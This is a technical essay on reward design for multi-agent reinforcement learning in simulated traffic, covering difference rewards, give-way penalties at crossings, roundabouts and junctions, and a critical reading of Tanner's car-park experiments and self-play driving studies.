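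Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

G measures how well the whole group does, for example as the sum of all the cars' task returns. The variable z is the states and actions of all the cars, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation without car i. Car i's reward is therefore the difference its presence makes to the group.

Suppose car A can either block an aisle for 10 steps to take a near space while cars B and C wait behind it, or spend 15 extra steps driving to a farther space without delaying the others. G is −0.001 for each step of delay to any car, and without A there would be no delay.

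| | A's delay | Total delay to B and C | A's own time reward | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the aisle | 10 | 20 | −0.010 | −0.030 |
| Drive on | 15 | 0 | −0.015 | −0.015 |

A's own reward is higher if it blocks the aisle, but its difference reward is higher if it drives on. G(z₋ᵢ) is the same in both rows because it excludes A, so any choice that raises A's difference reward raises G by the same amount.

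Giving every car the full group reward G would also favour driving on, but it would make learning harder. If a car elsewhere lost 40 steps for an unrelated reason, A's reward would fall by 0.040 whatever A did. With the difference reward, that loss appears in both parts and cancels. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* how other agents' contributions add noise to each agent's updates when all share one reward. They instead train a model to divide the team's reward between agents and time steps.

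All the noise can seldom be removed. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, agents' rewards cannot both stay aligned with the group's goal and each depend only on that agent's own actions. Difference rewards stay aligned and usually remove much of the noise.

Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, compared a form of difference reward with a shared group reward on a packing problem in which each agent chose a bin for one item. With 20 items and a fixed number of steps, 72% of runs with the difference reward came within one bin of the best result, while none with the group reward did.

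In the narrow-road game, let G be the sum of both cars' payoffs. Without car i, the other car would pass straight through and earn 10, so each car's difference reward is G − 10. With a reversing penalty of 1.0, these rewards raise each car's probability of reversing in the symmetric equilibrium from 0.48 to 0.735, and stand-offs fall from 27% to 7%. If G leaves out the reversing penalty, stand-offs fall to about 0.02%. Difference rewards correct the incentive to wait, but some stand-offs remain because both cars still see the same thing and choose independently, with no way to settle which of them should reverse.

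*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) shows the effect in a congestion problem with 100 agents. Each agent chooses one of five sections of a beach. A section with x agents produces a reward of xe^(−x/7), which is highest at 7 agents. There are too many agents for every section to hold 7, so the group does best with 7 on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth.

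With local rewards, each agent receives the reward of its own section. An agent that leaves the crowded section for one with 7 agents raises its own reward from almost 0 to about 2.55, while the group's total falls by about 0.02. If all agents follow this incentive until the sections are equally full, the total drops from about 10.3 to 5.7. In the experiments, agents did poorly with local rewards, better with the group reward, and better still with difference rewards.

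Difference rewards don't always work better than local rewards. Devlin and colleagues also had four agents search a grid for points of interest, where they seldom got in one another's way. Local rewards worked as well as difference rewards on a small grid and better on a larger one. Adding potential-based shaping to the difference rewards then improved performance by 196% and gave the best result. A quiet road may resemble the grid more than the beach, in which case a car's own reward could be the better training signal.

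Devlin and colleagues also point out that difference rewards can change a game's equilibria. This helps when the original reward gives each car an incentive to block the others, but it is a risk when the group reward G already describes the task correctly. For the second case, they propose using G(z₋ᵢ) as a potential, which preserves the equilibria of G. In their tests, this performed better than G alone.

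*Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) explains that the main practical difficulty is calculating G(z₋ᵢ). In the beach problem, the designer can subtract one person from a formula. In traffic, removing a car may change how every other car drives from then on, so an exact calculation for seven cars would take seven extra simulations of each episode, each with a different car missing. Estimates take less computation, and researchers have used them for problems as large as air traffic across the United States. When the reward function is unknown, the method in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to predict the reward and estimates the difference from its predictions. The car's training signal then includes the network's errors as well as the car's effect on traffic.

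## How give-way rules are written as penalties

Instead of calculating how much each car delays the others, a designer can decide in advance which car should go first and penalise a car that does not wait. A give-way penalty is a negative reward for continuing when a stated rule says another car should go first. To write one, the designer has to choose:

- when the rule applies;
- which act incurs the penalty;
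- how large the penalty is;
- whether the car can observe the facts that trigger it.

Any of these choices can make the penalty differ from the rule it stands for.

### Where penalties depart from rules

*Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) trains a simulated driver and a simulated pedestrian together at a zebra crossing, where the driver has to give way. The driver receives a penalty of 30 on first coming within 5 metres of the crossing if, at that moment, the pedestrian is within 2 metres of the crossing, measured along the road, and within 3 metres of the kerb. If the pedestrian is still 4 metres from the kerb at that moment, the driver receives no penalty, even if the pedestrian reaches the crossing a moment later and has to wait. A driver who stops 3 metres short of the crossing and lets the pedestrian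 cross may still receive the penalty. Because the penalty applies only once, a driver who has already received it has no further reason to give way except to avoid a collision.

The effect of a stop-sign rule depends on which act it penalises. In *CaRL* (2025), a method for training driving policies with simple rewards, an episode ends if the car crosses a stop sign without first stopping completely. A car that stops and then pulls out in front of someone still satisfies this rule. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) has no penalty at stop lines because it treats them as yield signs, where a car should stop only for another vehicle. *MTA-RL* (2026) uses a single distance-based formula to encourage slowing for traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The formula covers how a car approaches but not when it may go again, which differs for lights, signs and pedestrians.

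The size of a penalty can also depend on factors unrelated to the offence. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a model that turns camera images and text into throttle and steering commands. They wrote parts of the UK Highway Code as three logical checks, covering speed, following distance and priority for pedestrians and cyclists. Each check that applies scores +1 if passed and −1 if failed, and the rule reward is the average score plus 0.05 times the share of checks passed. If only the priority check applies, failing to yield lowers the reward by 2.05. If the other two also apply and the car passes them, the same failure lowers it by only 0.68.

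A separate vision model provides the facts for these checks. If it misses a pedestrian, the priority check doesn't apply and driving on incurs no penalty. The evaluation uses the same facts, so the best model's count of zero priority violations would leave out any involving a pedestrian the vision model missed. Across all three checks, the pass rate rose from 92.9% before training with the rule reward to 97.6% for the best model. But the priority check measures only whether an action begins the required slowing, and the tests used recorded moments from CARLA without letting the model drive, so they can't show whether a pedestrian would have got across.

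### A zone ahead of a circulating car

Cars entering a roundabout must give way to those already going round. Bacchiani, Molinari and Patander (2019), in *Microscopic Traffic Simulation by Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained up to six cars at a time on a roundabout with three entries. The cars follow fixed paths and control only their speed. Each car gets 1 for reaching its exit and loses 1 for crashing or running out of time. It also loses k_y = 0.05 if it crosses the zone ahead of a circulating car when entering.

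The zone covers the distance the circulating car travels in three seconds, which is 24 metres at 8 m/s and 15 metres at 5 m/s. Scaling it with speed makes sense, since a slower car leaves more time to enter safely. But a stationary car has no zone. If a circulating car stops to avoid another car forcing its way in, the entering car can cross in front of it without penalty, even though the stopped car still has priority.

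The entering car receives a top-down view of the surrounding 50-metre square, but not the length of the zone. It has to estimate the other car's speed from the four latest images. The information that determines the penalty is therefore available, but the network has to learn to extract it.

Another penalty, also 0.05, discourages following too closely. It does not apply when the car ahead is entering the roundabout and cutting in, so the circulating driver isn't penalised for a gap that someone else has closed. The description does not specify whether a car that fails to yield loses k_y once or at every step it spends in the zone. If the penalty applies at every step, 20 steps at 0.05 would add up to the penalty for a crash.

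### Penalties for going and for waiting

A car can avoid every penalty for failing to yield by never moving. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also penalise unnecessary waiting. Their car loses 1 point of reward for failing to yield and 0.02 for failing to proceed when it has the right of way. At the junction of a major and a minor road, it is the only car that learns, and the surrounding traffic is scripted.

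For each of up to 32 nearby vehicles, the car receives an input indicating whether that vehicle has priority over it, so it never has to work this out itself. Outside a simulator, some other system would have to supply this information reliably. If the car had to guess, these weights would make it very cautious. If another vehicle has priority with probability q, the expected penalty is q for going and 0.02(1 − q) for waiting one step, so waiting is better whenever q is above about 2%.

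*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises unnecessary stops more heavily, by as much as it rewards a correct stop. Its penalty for violations is still much larger.

### Giving up a parking space

Tanner's car park has no lanes or right of way, so its give-way rule concerns parking spaces. When cars can change their goals, Tanner penalises a car for each step it keeps a space as its declared goal while another car is closer to that space. The penalty is meant to encourage the car to look elsewhere, since the closer car will probably get there first.

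The rule has four versions, which Tanner calls give-way contexts. A local context (L) counts only the other cars whose positions a car observes, while a global context (G) counts every car. A same-goal context (S) counts only cars that have declared the same space, while an any-goal context (A) counts cars with any goal.

Suppose car A has declared space P as its goal, and car B is always closer to P than A is. B starts with no declared goal on the far side of the car park, where A does not track it. B then declares P, drives close enough for A to track it, and switches to another space. The table shows when A incurs a penalty.

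| What B has just done | Local, same goal | Local, any goal | Global, same goal | Global, any goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started far away with no goal | No | No | No | Yes |
| Declared P | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Come close enough to track | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switched to another space | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In Tanner's notation, whenever the local same-goal rule (L, S) applies, so do the other three, and whenever any of the four applies, so does the global any-goal rule (G, A). The local any-goal rule (L, A) and the global same-goal rule (G, S) can each apply without the other. When B has declared P from far away, (G, S) applies but (L, A) does not, and once B has switched, (L, A) applies but (G, S) does not.

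Giving way makes the most sense when both cars want P. After B switches away from P, A gains nothing by abandoning it unless the cars' paths cross. Distance is also measured in a straight line, so B may count as closer even when it is stuck behind a row of parked cars.

The global any-goal rule can penalise a car whichever goal it declares. If car A follows car B down an aisle and every free space is ahead of both cars, B is closer to all the spaces. A incurs a penalty for declaring any of them, although B can take only one.

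Penalising A for keeping its declared goal causes a different problem, because A can drop the declaration and still drive towards P. Suppose the give-way penalty is 0.01 per step. A loses 0.2 if it keeps the goal for 20 steps. At the rates given earlier, it loses 0.05 for dropping the goal and 0.04 for spending 20 steps without one, a total of 0.09. Ignoring the small progress reward, A loses less than half as much by hiding where it is going, and B is no better off.

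A also cannot see an untracked car, so Tanner gives the cars extra information in some runs. For each parking space it tracks, a car receives the distances of the closest car and the closest car that has declared the space. Without this information, A incurs a global penalty in situations it can't tell apart from harmless ones. If a closer, unseen car is present in 30% of these similar-looking situations, the 0.01 penalty averages 0.003 per step across all of them. The penalty then discourages A from declaring a goal in general, because A can't tell when it should give way. Tanner's labels for the training schemes put the information first, so (G, L, S) means that the cars have the extra information and incur the penalty under the local same-goal rule.

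### When the time saved outweighs the penalty

Most designers add the give-way penalty to the other reward terms. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (2025), for example, uses a weighted sum of seven terms, including separate terms for yielding and cooperation. With such a sum, an agent gains by breaking the rule if the reward for the time saved outweighs the penalty and the added risk of a crash.

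At the zebra crossing, the driver receives a reward of 40 − 0.5t for arriving at time t. If there is no collision, breaking the give-way rule increases the driver's total reward only if it saves more than 60 units of simulated time, because the penalty is 30 and each unit saved adds 0.5.

The roundabout penalty is much easier to outweigh. Suppose a car is 100 steps from its exit at its preferred speed. Bacchiani and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so the exit reward is worth about 0.366 at the start. The car also earns 0.001 per step for driving at its preferred speed, which adds about 0.063. Waiting n steps first multiplies the total by 0.99ⁿ, so the car loses

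0.429 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

This is about 0.049 after 12 steps and 0.053 after 13. So pushing in is better than waiting 13 steps or more, if the car loses k_y only once and can enter without a crash.

The incentive to push in grows as time runs out. Missing the time limit turns a reward of 1 into a loss of 1, so near the limit a car can expect more reward by pushing in if this raises its chance of arriving in time by more than 2.5 percentage points. Bacchiani and colleagues used this effect to vary driving styles. During training, each car could observe the fraction of its time that had passed. Afterwards, they set this number by hand and called it the aggressiveness level. At higher levels, cars drove faster on average and reached their exits less often. The same reward function, with the same penalty for failing to give way, can therefore produce quite different driving depending on how urgent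 a trip appears. They did not report how often cars failed to yield.

The penalty is also the same whether a car delays one other driver or a long queue. Raising the penalty discourages more violations but can stop the car from entering at all. In traffic so steady that the zone never clears, a car that pushes in ends with 1 − k_y and one that waits ends with −1, before discounting and the small speed reward. If k_y is above 2, the car scores higher by waiting at the entrance until its time runs out.

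### Ranking the objectives

Li and Czarnecki avoid this trade-off by ranking the objectives instead of adding them. Safety comes first, then traffic rules, then comfort and speed. The car learns separate estimates of future reward for safety and for traffic rules. At each step, a simple filter first removes impossible lane changes. The car then discards every action whose safety estimate is more than 0.2 below the best one. From the remaining actions, it discards those whose estimate for traffic rules is more than 0.2 below the best. It chooses among the rest using a fixed preference for accelerating gently up to the speed limit.

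Suppose a car is waiting at a junction and entering is safe enough to pass the first test. If another vehicle has priority, entering scores −1 for traffic rules and waiting scores 0, so the car discards entering. Saving time cannot change this, because speed matters only among actions that the rules allow. If the car has priority, waiting one step scores −0.02 and entering scores 0. The rules allow both actions, and the car enters because it prefers to accelerate.

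The 0.2 margin still allows some violations. An action with a 15% chance of failing to yield scores about −0.15, so it passes. The margin also applies afresh at every step, so waiting can pass each time, however long the car has already waited. Li and Czarnecki show that the accumulated shortfall on an objective stays below the margin divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that limit would be 20, equivalent to 20 failures to yield.

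A ranking can also produce a car that never enters. The safety reward is −1 for a collision, and also when a collision is less than three seconds away at current speeds and getting closer. In heavy traffic, entering may always score below waiting by more than the safety margin of 0.2. The car then rules out entering as unsafe, so the penalty for failing to proceed has no effect. A wider margin would let the car go but would also accept more risk. Li and Czarnecki adjusted the safety margin by hand before testing, so a designer who uses a ranking has to choose margins instead of weights.

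The study compared the ranked objectives with a weighted sum of the same rewards across 1,000 random episodes. One version of the ranked agent also learned to avoid each nearby vehicle separately and combined the results.

| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Wrong lane for a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, each vehicle learned separately | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

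During one phase of training, the weighted-sum agent had fewer collisions. Videos showed that this was because it had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait until all the traffic had cleared.

The results favour ranking but do not isolate its effect, because the ranked agents also learned and explored each objective separately, which may account for much of the improvement. An agent that crashes in a third of its episodes has not learned to drive, regardless of the weight placed on priority. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights without much success and acknowledge that a good set might exist. At least in their training curves, they also count running out of time as a failure to yield, which groups a car that never enters with one that pushes in.

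Someone also has to decide how the rules are ranked. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for judging driving, starts with an initial ranking and a collection of human preferences. Its algorithm repeatedly makes the swap between two rule groups that most improves agreement with the preferences, and stops when no swap helps. The revised rankings agreed with people significantly better than the initial one.

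*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on each rule separately to avoid weighing rules against each other. The reward measures how clearly the car satisfies or violates the rule, but does not encourage it to reach its destination. The estimated future reward fell as the car got closer, because fewer steps remained in which to collect it, so the designers had to add a reward for progress.

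### Rules that a car cannot break

A hard constraint removes the forbidden action. If the simulator prevents a car from entering while another has priority, no saving in time can outweigh the rule. But a car may then have to wait forever. Bacchiani and colleagues describe this problem in conventional traffic simulators, where a car with fixed rules never moves if the car with priority is also yielding. If four cars arrive at a crossroads together and each must give way to the right, none of them will move.

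Ending the episode after a violation, as *CaRL* does at stop signs, is a less absolute alternative. As with a crash that ends the episode, the car forfeits a great deal of reward if the violation happens near the start of a route and very little if it happens near the end. To discourage endless waiting, *CaRL* also ends an episode when a car has been almost stationary for more than 90 seconds. Neither event carries an additional penalty, so a car about to reach the 90-second limit loses no more reward by ignoring a stop sign than by continuing to wait, provided it doesn't hit anything.

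When several agents learn together, forbidding dangerous moves may prevent collisions without teaching the agents to take turns. Ritz and colleagues give the example of agents that deadlock when they all need to leave through the same exit. In their simulated factory, they wrote the rules as penalties instead. An agent gained 1 for each finished task and lost 0.1 per step, 0.2 for using a machine, 0.1 for trying to leave the marked paths and 0.4 for colliding with another agent.

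Agents gained nothing by breaking the rules on paths and collisions, because the simulator left an agent where it was if it tried an impossible move. An emergency signal did create a conflict, because agents were supposed to freeze while it was on but could finish sooner by moving. Ritz and colleagues call the freeze rule a hard constraint, although they enforced it with a penalty of 1. Moving during an emergency saved a step worth 0.1, so obeying was clearly better.

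Six agents that trained with all the penalties from the start obeyed the signal but did not finish their tasks within the 50-step limit. Another group trained for about 2,500 episodes without the penalties for machines, collisions and emergencies, then for about 2,500 more with them. These agents finished in time and seldom broke any rule. Both groups ended with the same penalties, so the first group's problem seems to come from how it was trained.

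This reading depends on how the experiment handled the end of an episode. With the whole reward in the potential and a final potential of zero, giving agents the shaping reward for the last change in potential would have cancelled all the earlier penalties and rewards and left every policy with the same total.

Independent learners gave a similar result in a test with eight agents and no emergency signal. Adding the penalties in stages reduced violations almost as much as applying them all from the start, and the agents finished faster. The benefit was smaller for agents that learned from a shared reward, and those trained with one such algorithm finished only slightly sooner than with the full penalties. This suggests letting cars learn to drive before introducing a give-way penalty. But Ritz and colleagues also made the agents explore more each time they changed the penalties, which may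 explain some of the improvement.

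## What give-way penalties did in a simulated car park

Tanner ran two experiments in which seven cars competed for parking spaces. In one, the penalty for changing a declared goal rose from 0 to 0.3. In the other, the give-way penalty, which a car incurs on every step it keeps a goal it should give up, rose from 0 to 0.2. In both, cars facing higher penalties spent more time driving towards spaces they had not declared, although Tanner reports this for the give-way penalty only under the broadest rule.

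### Raising the penalty for changing goals

Every car begins an episode without a goal, a state that Tanner calls exploring. In these runs, a car tracks only the nearest available parking space, and at each step it either declares that space as its goal or has no goal. A car can switch spaces only by dropping its current goal and declaring another later. Dropping a goal carries the same penalty as changing it, so a car cannot avoid the penalty by switching in two steps.

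With a higher penalty, cars spent more time without a declared goal, and more often drove towards the nearest space while they had none. They also dropped fewer goals and lost fewer. A car loses its goal when another car parks there or when a different space becomes the nearest. Tanner concludes that the cars waited to declare a space until they were certain it was a good one. The text gives the penalty at which this change begins as about 0.8, which is outside the tested range and probably a misprint, perhaps for 0.08.

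The weights may explain why cars would wait. At the rates given earlier, a car without a goal loses 0.00275 for each step towards the space, counting the progress reward it misses. Suppose it takes ten more steps to find out whether the space is a good choice. A car that waits loses 0.0275. Declaring at once avoids that loss, but the car may have to drop the goal later. If the penalty for dropping it is 0.05, waiting is better only when the chance of a bad choice is above 55%. A penalty of 0.3 lowers that threshold to about 9%.

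Tanner attributes the fall in lost goals to better choices, because cars that had a goal kept moving towards it almost all the time. But a car that declares a space from 10 steps away instead of 30 gives rivals a third as long to take it, so lost goals per episode would fall even if the cars chose no better than before. A fairer measure would be lost goals divided by the number of steps during which cars had a declared goal.

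It is also hard to tell how much of the undeclared driving was deliberate. The spaces surround an open square, so a car that is only looking around will often move closer to one of them. The description doesn't specify whether the figure is a share of all steps or only of those without a goal. If it is a share of all steps, it could rise simply because cars spent more time without a goal.

With penalties smaller than 0.005, the cars tended to halt and few of them parked. Tanner does not explain this, but it may be because an untrained car switches almost at random between having a goal and not having one. It earns the progress reward only while it has a goal, so it would get little consistent guidance. Above 0.005, the penalty had no clear effect on how often cars parked. Tanner calls the undeclared driving selfish, but nothing here suggests that it kept other cars from parking. It may still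 have delayed them, which the parking rate does not measure.

### Six give-way schemes

The give-way experiment used the four rules described earlier, which count either only tracked cars or all cars, and either only cars with the same goal or cars with any goal. Tanner trained cars under six schemes: each local rule with and without the extra information about other cars' distances, and each global rule with that information.

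The main measure is conformity, the share of time steps on which a car changed its goal when a rule said it should:

P(new goal ≠ current goal | the rule applies)

Tanner measured conformity to all the rules in every scheme, including rules that carried no penalty. For the global rules, the measure covers only cases where a car does not track the closer car, which is called "unseen" here.

When the give-way penalty was zero, the cars did not follow any of the rules. Tanner finds this unsurprising, because each car learns only from its own reward. But the reward also discouraged giving way, because dropping a goal carried a penalty of 0.05, while a car that kept its goal until a rival parked there lost it automatically, apparently without a penalty. Cars learned to park with a penalty of only 0.005 for dropping a goal, so a run at that level would have better tested whether they give way without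 a further incentive.

As the give-way penalty rose, cars conformed more to the enforced rule and to any narrower rules it included. Cars trained under the local any-goal rule gave up goals in same-goal cases more often than cars trained under the local same-goal rule. Tanner suggests this is because the broader rule applies more often, so cars incur its penalty more often and have more experience to learn from.

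The global any-goal rule covers every case, so it allows a comparison between them. From most to least conformity, the order was:

1. A seen car with the same goal
2. An unseen car with the same goal
3. A seen car with any goal
4. An unseen car with any goal

The penalty per step is the same in all four cases, but how much a car loses by giving up the space varies. If another car is closer and heading for the same space, the first car will probably lose it anyway. If the closer car is going elsewhere, the first car gives up a space it could have had. The order is therefore what one would expect from cars that maximise only their own return.

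Under this scheme, cars also spent more time without a goal and more time driving towards undeclared spaces as the penalty rose. Tanner concludes that collaboration does not arise in these models without selfishness. However, the paper reports driving towards undeclared spaces only for this scheme, so the conclusion may not hold for the narrower rules.

### Driving to a space without declaring it

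A likely explanation is the loophole noted earlier, in which a car avoids the give-way penalty by dropping its declared goal and driving to the space anyway. Tanner did not test this, but the weights support it. Suppose car A drives towards a space for 30 steps, with another car close enough to trigger the penalty throughout. The table shows what A loses under two levels of the give-way penalty. It includes the 0.0225 of progress reward that A forgoes without a goal, and leaves out the time penalty, which is the same in every row.

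| What car A does | Loss at 0.01 per step | Loss at 0.2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the space as its declared goal | 0.30 | 6.00 |
| Drops the goal and drives there anyway | 0.1325 | 0.1325 |
| Never declares the space | 0.0825 | 0.0825 |

At the highest penalty, car A loses six times the reward for parking if it keeps its goal. It can avoid the penalty by turning away to another space, which would help the other car, or by driving on without declaring a goal. The penalty therefore gives A no reason to prefer turning away.

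A loses a total of 0.00275 per step when it has no goal, so whenever the give-way penalty is higher than that, A loses less by never declaring a contested space. The highest penalty tested is more than 70 times higher. At that level, A gains by dropping an existing goal even if it would otherwise have kept that goal for only one more step.

This loophole works even if a car needs a declared goal to park, because A can declare one at the last moment. Declaring carries no penalty, and the give-way penalty applies only while another car is closer to the space. A can therefore drive there undeclared until it is the closest car, then declare the space and park. Tanner defines parking as reaching "its parking space", which suggests that a car does need a goal, but doesn't explain what happens when a car without one reaches a space. The simulator code that Tanner (2022) published would show whether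 a goal is necessary.

Under an any-goal rule, a car that doesn't declare its goal can also lead others to stop declaring theirs. Suppose car B has declared the space as its goal, and car A overtakes it without declaring one. B now incurs the penalty, because the rule counts any closer car, whatever its goal. A incurs none. B can stop the penalty by dropping its declaration, but then neither car can observe the other's goal. Under a same-goal rule, B could keep its goal without a penalty, since A has not declared the space.

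The global any-goal rule also applies very often. If seven cars are scattered at random, only one is closest to any given space, and the other six would incur the penalty for declaring it. The actual share of cars penalised is lower here, because each car can declare only the space nearest to it. Still, frequent penalties give cars a strong reason to avoid declaring a space, which fits the increase in undeclared driving under this rule.

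A designer could close the loophole by penalising cars more for having no goal. But to match a give-way penalty of 0.2, that penalty would have to be almost 0.2 per step, and five steps of genuine searching would cancel the reward for parking. Penalising movement towards a contested space would target the behaviour more directly, but it would also penalise cars that are only passing the space on the way elsewhere. A give-way penalty below 0.00275 would remove the incentive to hide a goal from the start, but may be too weak to teach cars to give way.

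### What conformity leaves out

Each car tracked only one space, so it could change a declared goal only by dropping it. Conformity in these runs therefore measures how often cars stopped declaring a goal. A car that drops its goal counts the same whether it turns away or drives to the space anyway.

Once a car drops its goal, the measure no longer covers it, because the rules apply only to cars with a goal. A car that kept a contested goal for 49 steps and dropped it on the 50th, in time for its rival to park, would conform on one step out of 50, or 2%. If another car dropped its goal on the first contested step and then raced its rival to the space without declaring it, it would score 100%, because only that one step would count. A car that never declares a goal is not counted. Conformity can therefore rise because cars have stopped declaring contested spaces, even if no more of them give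 way.

The paper also gives no base rate to compare conformity with. If cars dropped their goals at random on 10% of steps, their conformity to every rule would be 10%, even if they ignored their neighbours. At zero penalty they did not drop goals in any of the situations covered by the rules, so the later rise reflects a change in behaviour. But the penalty may have made cars more likely to drop goals in general. To show that they respond to closer cars, Tanner would need to report how often they dropped goals when no rule applied. The paper counts dropped goals per episode under the broadest rule, but does not count those cases separately.

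To call an act cooperative under the definition used earlier, we need to know whether the closer car parked sooner and how much time the other car lost. We can't tell either for the give-way runs, because the text gives no parking rates, crash rates or journey times for them. Conformity and the count of dropped goals don't measure whether anyone benefited.

### Giving way to unseen cars

Cars trained under the local any-goal rule without extra information also conformed noticeably more than cars trained under the local same-goal rule when a closer car had the same goal, although neither group could observe that car. Tanner calls this "leaking" conformity and leaves the cause as an open question.

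An overlap between the rules could produce it. Tanner used the unseen cases because they were supposed to be completely separate from the local ones. They are separate from the cases under the matching local rule, but an unseen same-goal case can also be a local any-goal case. (The printed formula for the unseen cases uses an intersection where the surrounding text calls for a difference.)

Suppose car A has declared a space 20 units ahead. Car B, which A tracks, is 5 units ahead of A and has no goal. Car C, which A does not track, is 15 units ahead of A and has declared the same space. Under the local any-goal rule, A incurs a penalty because of B, which it can see. If A drops its goal, the measure also records that A gave way to C, although C did not affect the decision. Under the local same-goal rule, B triggers no penalty, so A has no reason to drop its goal. The leak would therefore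 appear under the any-goal rule but not the same-goal rule, as Tanner found.

This explanation also fits the finding that the leak did not shrink when cars under the local any-goal rule received the extra information about distances. B still triggers a penalty for A, so knowing about C as well gives A no reason to keep the goal. Tanner conjectures that the leak may arise because neither the local any-goal rule nor the global same-goal rule contains the other. That conjecture allows for the overlap but does not explain how it would affect the cars.

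Cars in this car park may often fail to observe a rival for the same space, because each car tracks only the nearest car, which can be a parked one. As a car approaches a space with parked cars beside it, one of them is likely to become the nearest, and the car then stops observing its moving rival. Under a local rule, the penalty for that rival also stops, even though both cars are still heading for the space.

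A general readiness to drop goals could also contribute to the leak by raising conformity in every case, seen or unseen. Splitting the unseen same-goal cases by whether the tracked car was also closer to the space could test the two explanations. If the leak came entirely from the overlap, it would disappear when the tracked car was farther away. If it remained, cars would be dropping goals more generally or picking up some indirect sign of the rival.

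### A single project without replications

Tanner presented the project at an undergraduate research conference. Both experiments used the same learning algorithm. The paper doesn't state how many times either experiment was repeated, though it averages several of its other results over two to six runs. It also gives the length of training as 16 million episodes, almost certainly a mistake for the 16 million steps used elsewhere. The results appear mostly in graphs, so the text gives the direction of each change but rarely its size. The project's public files include the data behind the graphs.

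Giving up a space is also unusually easy in the simulation, because cars can turn on the spot and drive freely across the open square. In a real car park, it may mean driving round the aisles again, so a penalty large enough to change behaviour in the simulation might be too small. Tanner suggests adding road rules, and trying algorithms that train less independently to see whether the cars give way without a penalty.

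No replication of either experiment appears to have been published, and later work on related problems is not a substitute. Qiu, Feng and colleagues (2024) use reinforcement learning to allocate parking in a multi-agent simulation, but this differs from having cars settle a conflict among themselves. Förster, Khan and Cremers address one of the car park's simplifications in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Navigation in Unconstrained Environments* by training several vehicles in a way that accounts for how real vehicles move. *CoPark* is closer in subject, but it trains parking cars without a reward term for yielding, so it cannot show what a give-way penalty does.

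## Which traffic rules emerge or fail in large-scale self-play

Cars trained through self-play can learn to give way even when their reward has no term for it, because yielding often prevents a crash. They have also learned to merge and to choose the correct lane for a turn, but some have learned to drive round a red light through the oncoming lane.

### Rules among a few cars

In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained small groups of cars to reach their destinations quickly without crashing. A car gains 1 for arriving and loses 1 for hitting something or leaving the road. In an episode of T steps, it also loses (1/T)(d/d₀) at every step, where d is its current distance from the destination and d₀ is its starting distance. A similarly small penalty discourages abrupt changes in its actions. The reward has no term for traffic lights,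 lanes or priority.

These terms can still make it worth stopping at a junction. Suppose T is 200 and a car is halfway to its destination. Waiting 20 steps lowers its reward by 20 × 0.5/200 = 0.05. Crashing instead of arriving would lower it by about 2, so waiting is better whenever going carries a crash risk above 2.5%. A car that can see the whole junction can often detect that the risk is lower, but a traffic light gives useful information to a car whose view is too poor for that.

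The experiments fit this account. A lone car had no need to follow the lights. Cars ran fewer red lights when more of them shared the junction, and fewer still when their simulated laser sensors randomly lost some readings. Lights also solve the problem of the two identical cars on the narrow road, because cars on crossing roads see different signals and a shared policy can make one go and the other wait. Each signal was only a number, and Pal and colleagues worked out after training which number the cars treated as red.

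Several other conventions appeared:

| Rule | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| Lanes | Circled the junction when there were few cars, but kept to two lanes on the right when there were more |
| Right of way | Left the junction in order of arrival 85.25% of the time |
| Following distance | Kept enough room to slow down safely 98.45% of the time |
| Fast lane | Sorted themselves by speed, with faster cars on the right |
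| Crosswalks | Mostly stayed more than 6 metres from pedestrians |

The cars kept to their lanes more consistently when they lost 25% or 50% of their sensor readings, but they learned poorly when they lost 75%. Human drivers in recorded traffic failed to keep the safe following distance 0.44% of the time, and the trained cars broke that rule about three and a half times as often. "Right of way" here means only that the first car to arrive leaves first, not that a main road has priority over a side road. In most of the tests, including the one for right of way, the cars followed fixed paths and controlled only their speed.

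Pal and colleagues also set out to maximise the sum of all the cars' returns, and part of the training algorithm used every car's observations. Their results therefore don't show what cars would learn if each maximised only its own return.

### Gigaflow's reward and scale

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on a far larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under 10 days on a computer with eight graphics processors. A single network controls all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, each of which optimises its own performance.

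The reward has nine terms, covering reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, forward speed, reversing, stop lines and time. None rewards giving way. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws most of the weights at random for each road user. Each road user observes its own weights but can't see its neighbours' weights or goals.

The time term subtracts just 0.000025 per second, and only while the car is moving or accelerating. This restriction is meant to make cars more willing to wait. Discounting matters much more. With a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, waiting 10 seconds reduces the value of all later rewards by about 3.3%. If those rewards are worth 1, the loss is more than 100 times what the time term would subtract for 10 seconds of driving.

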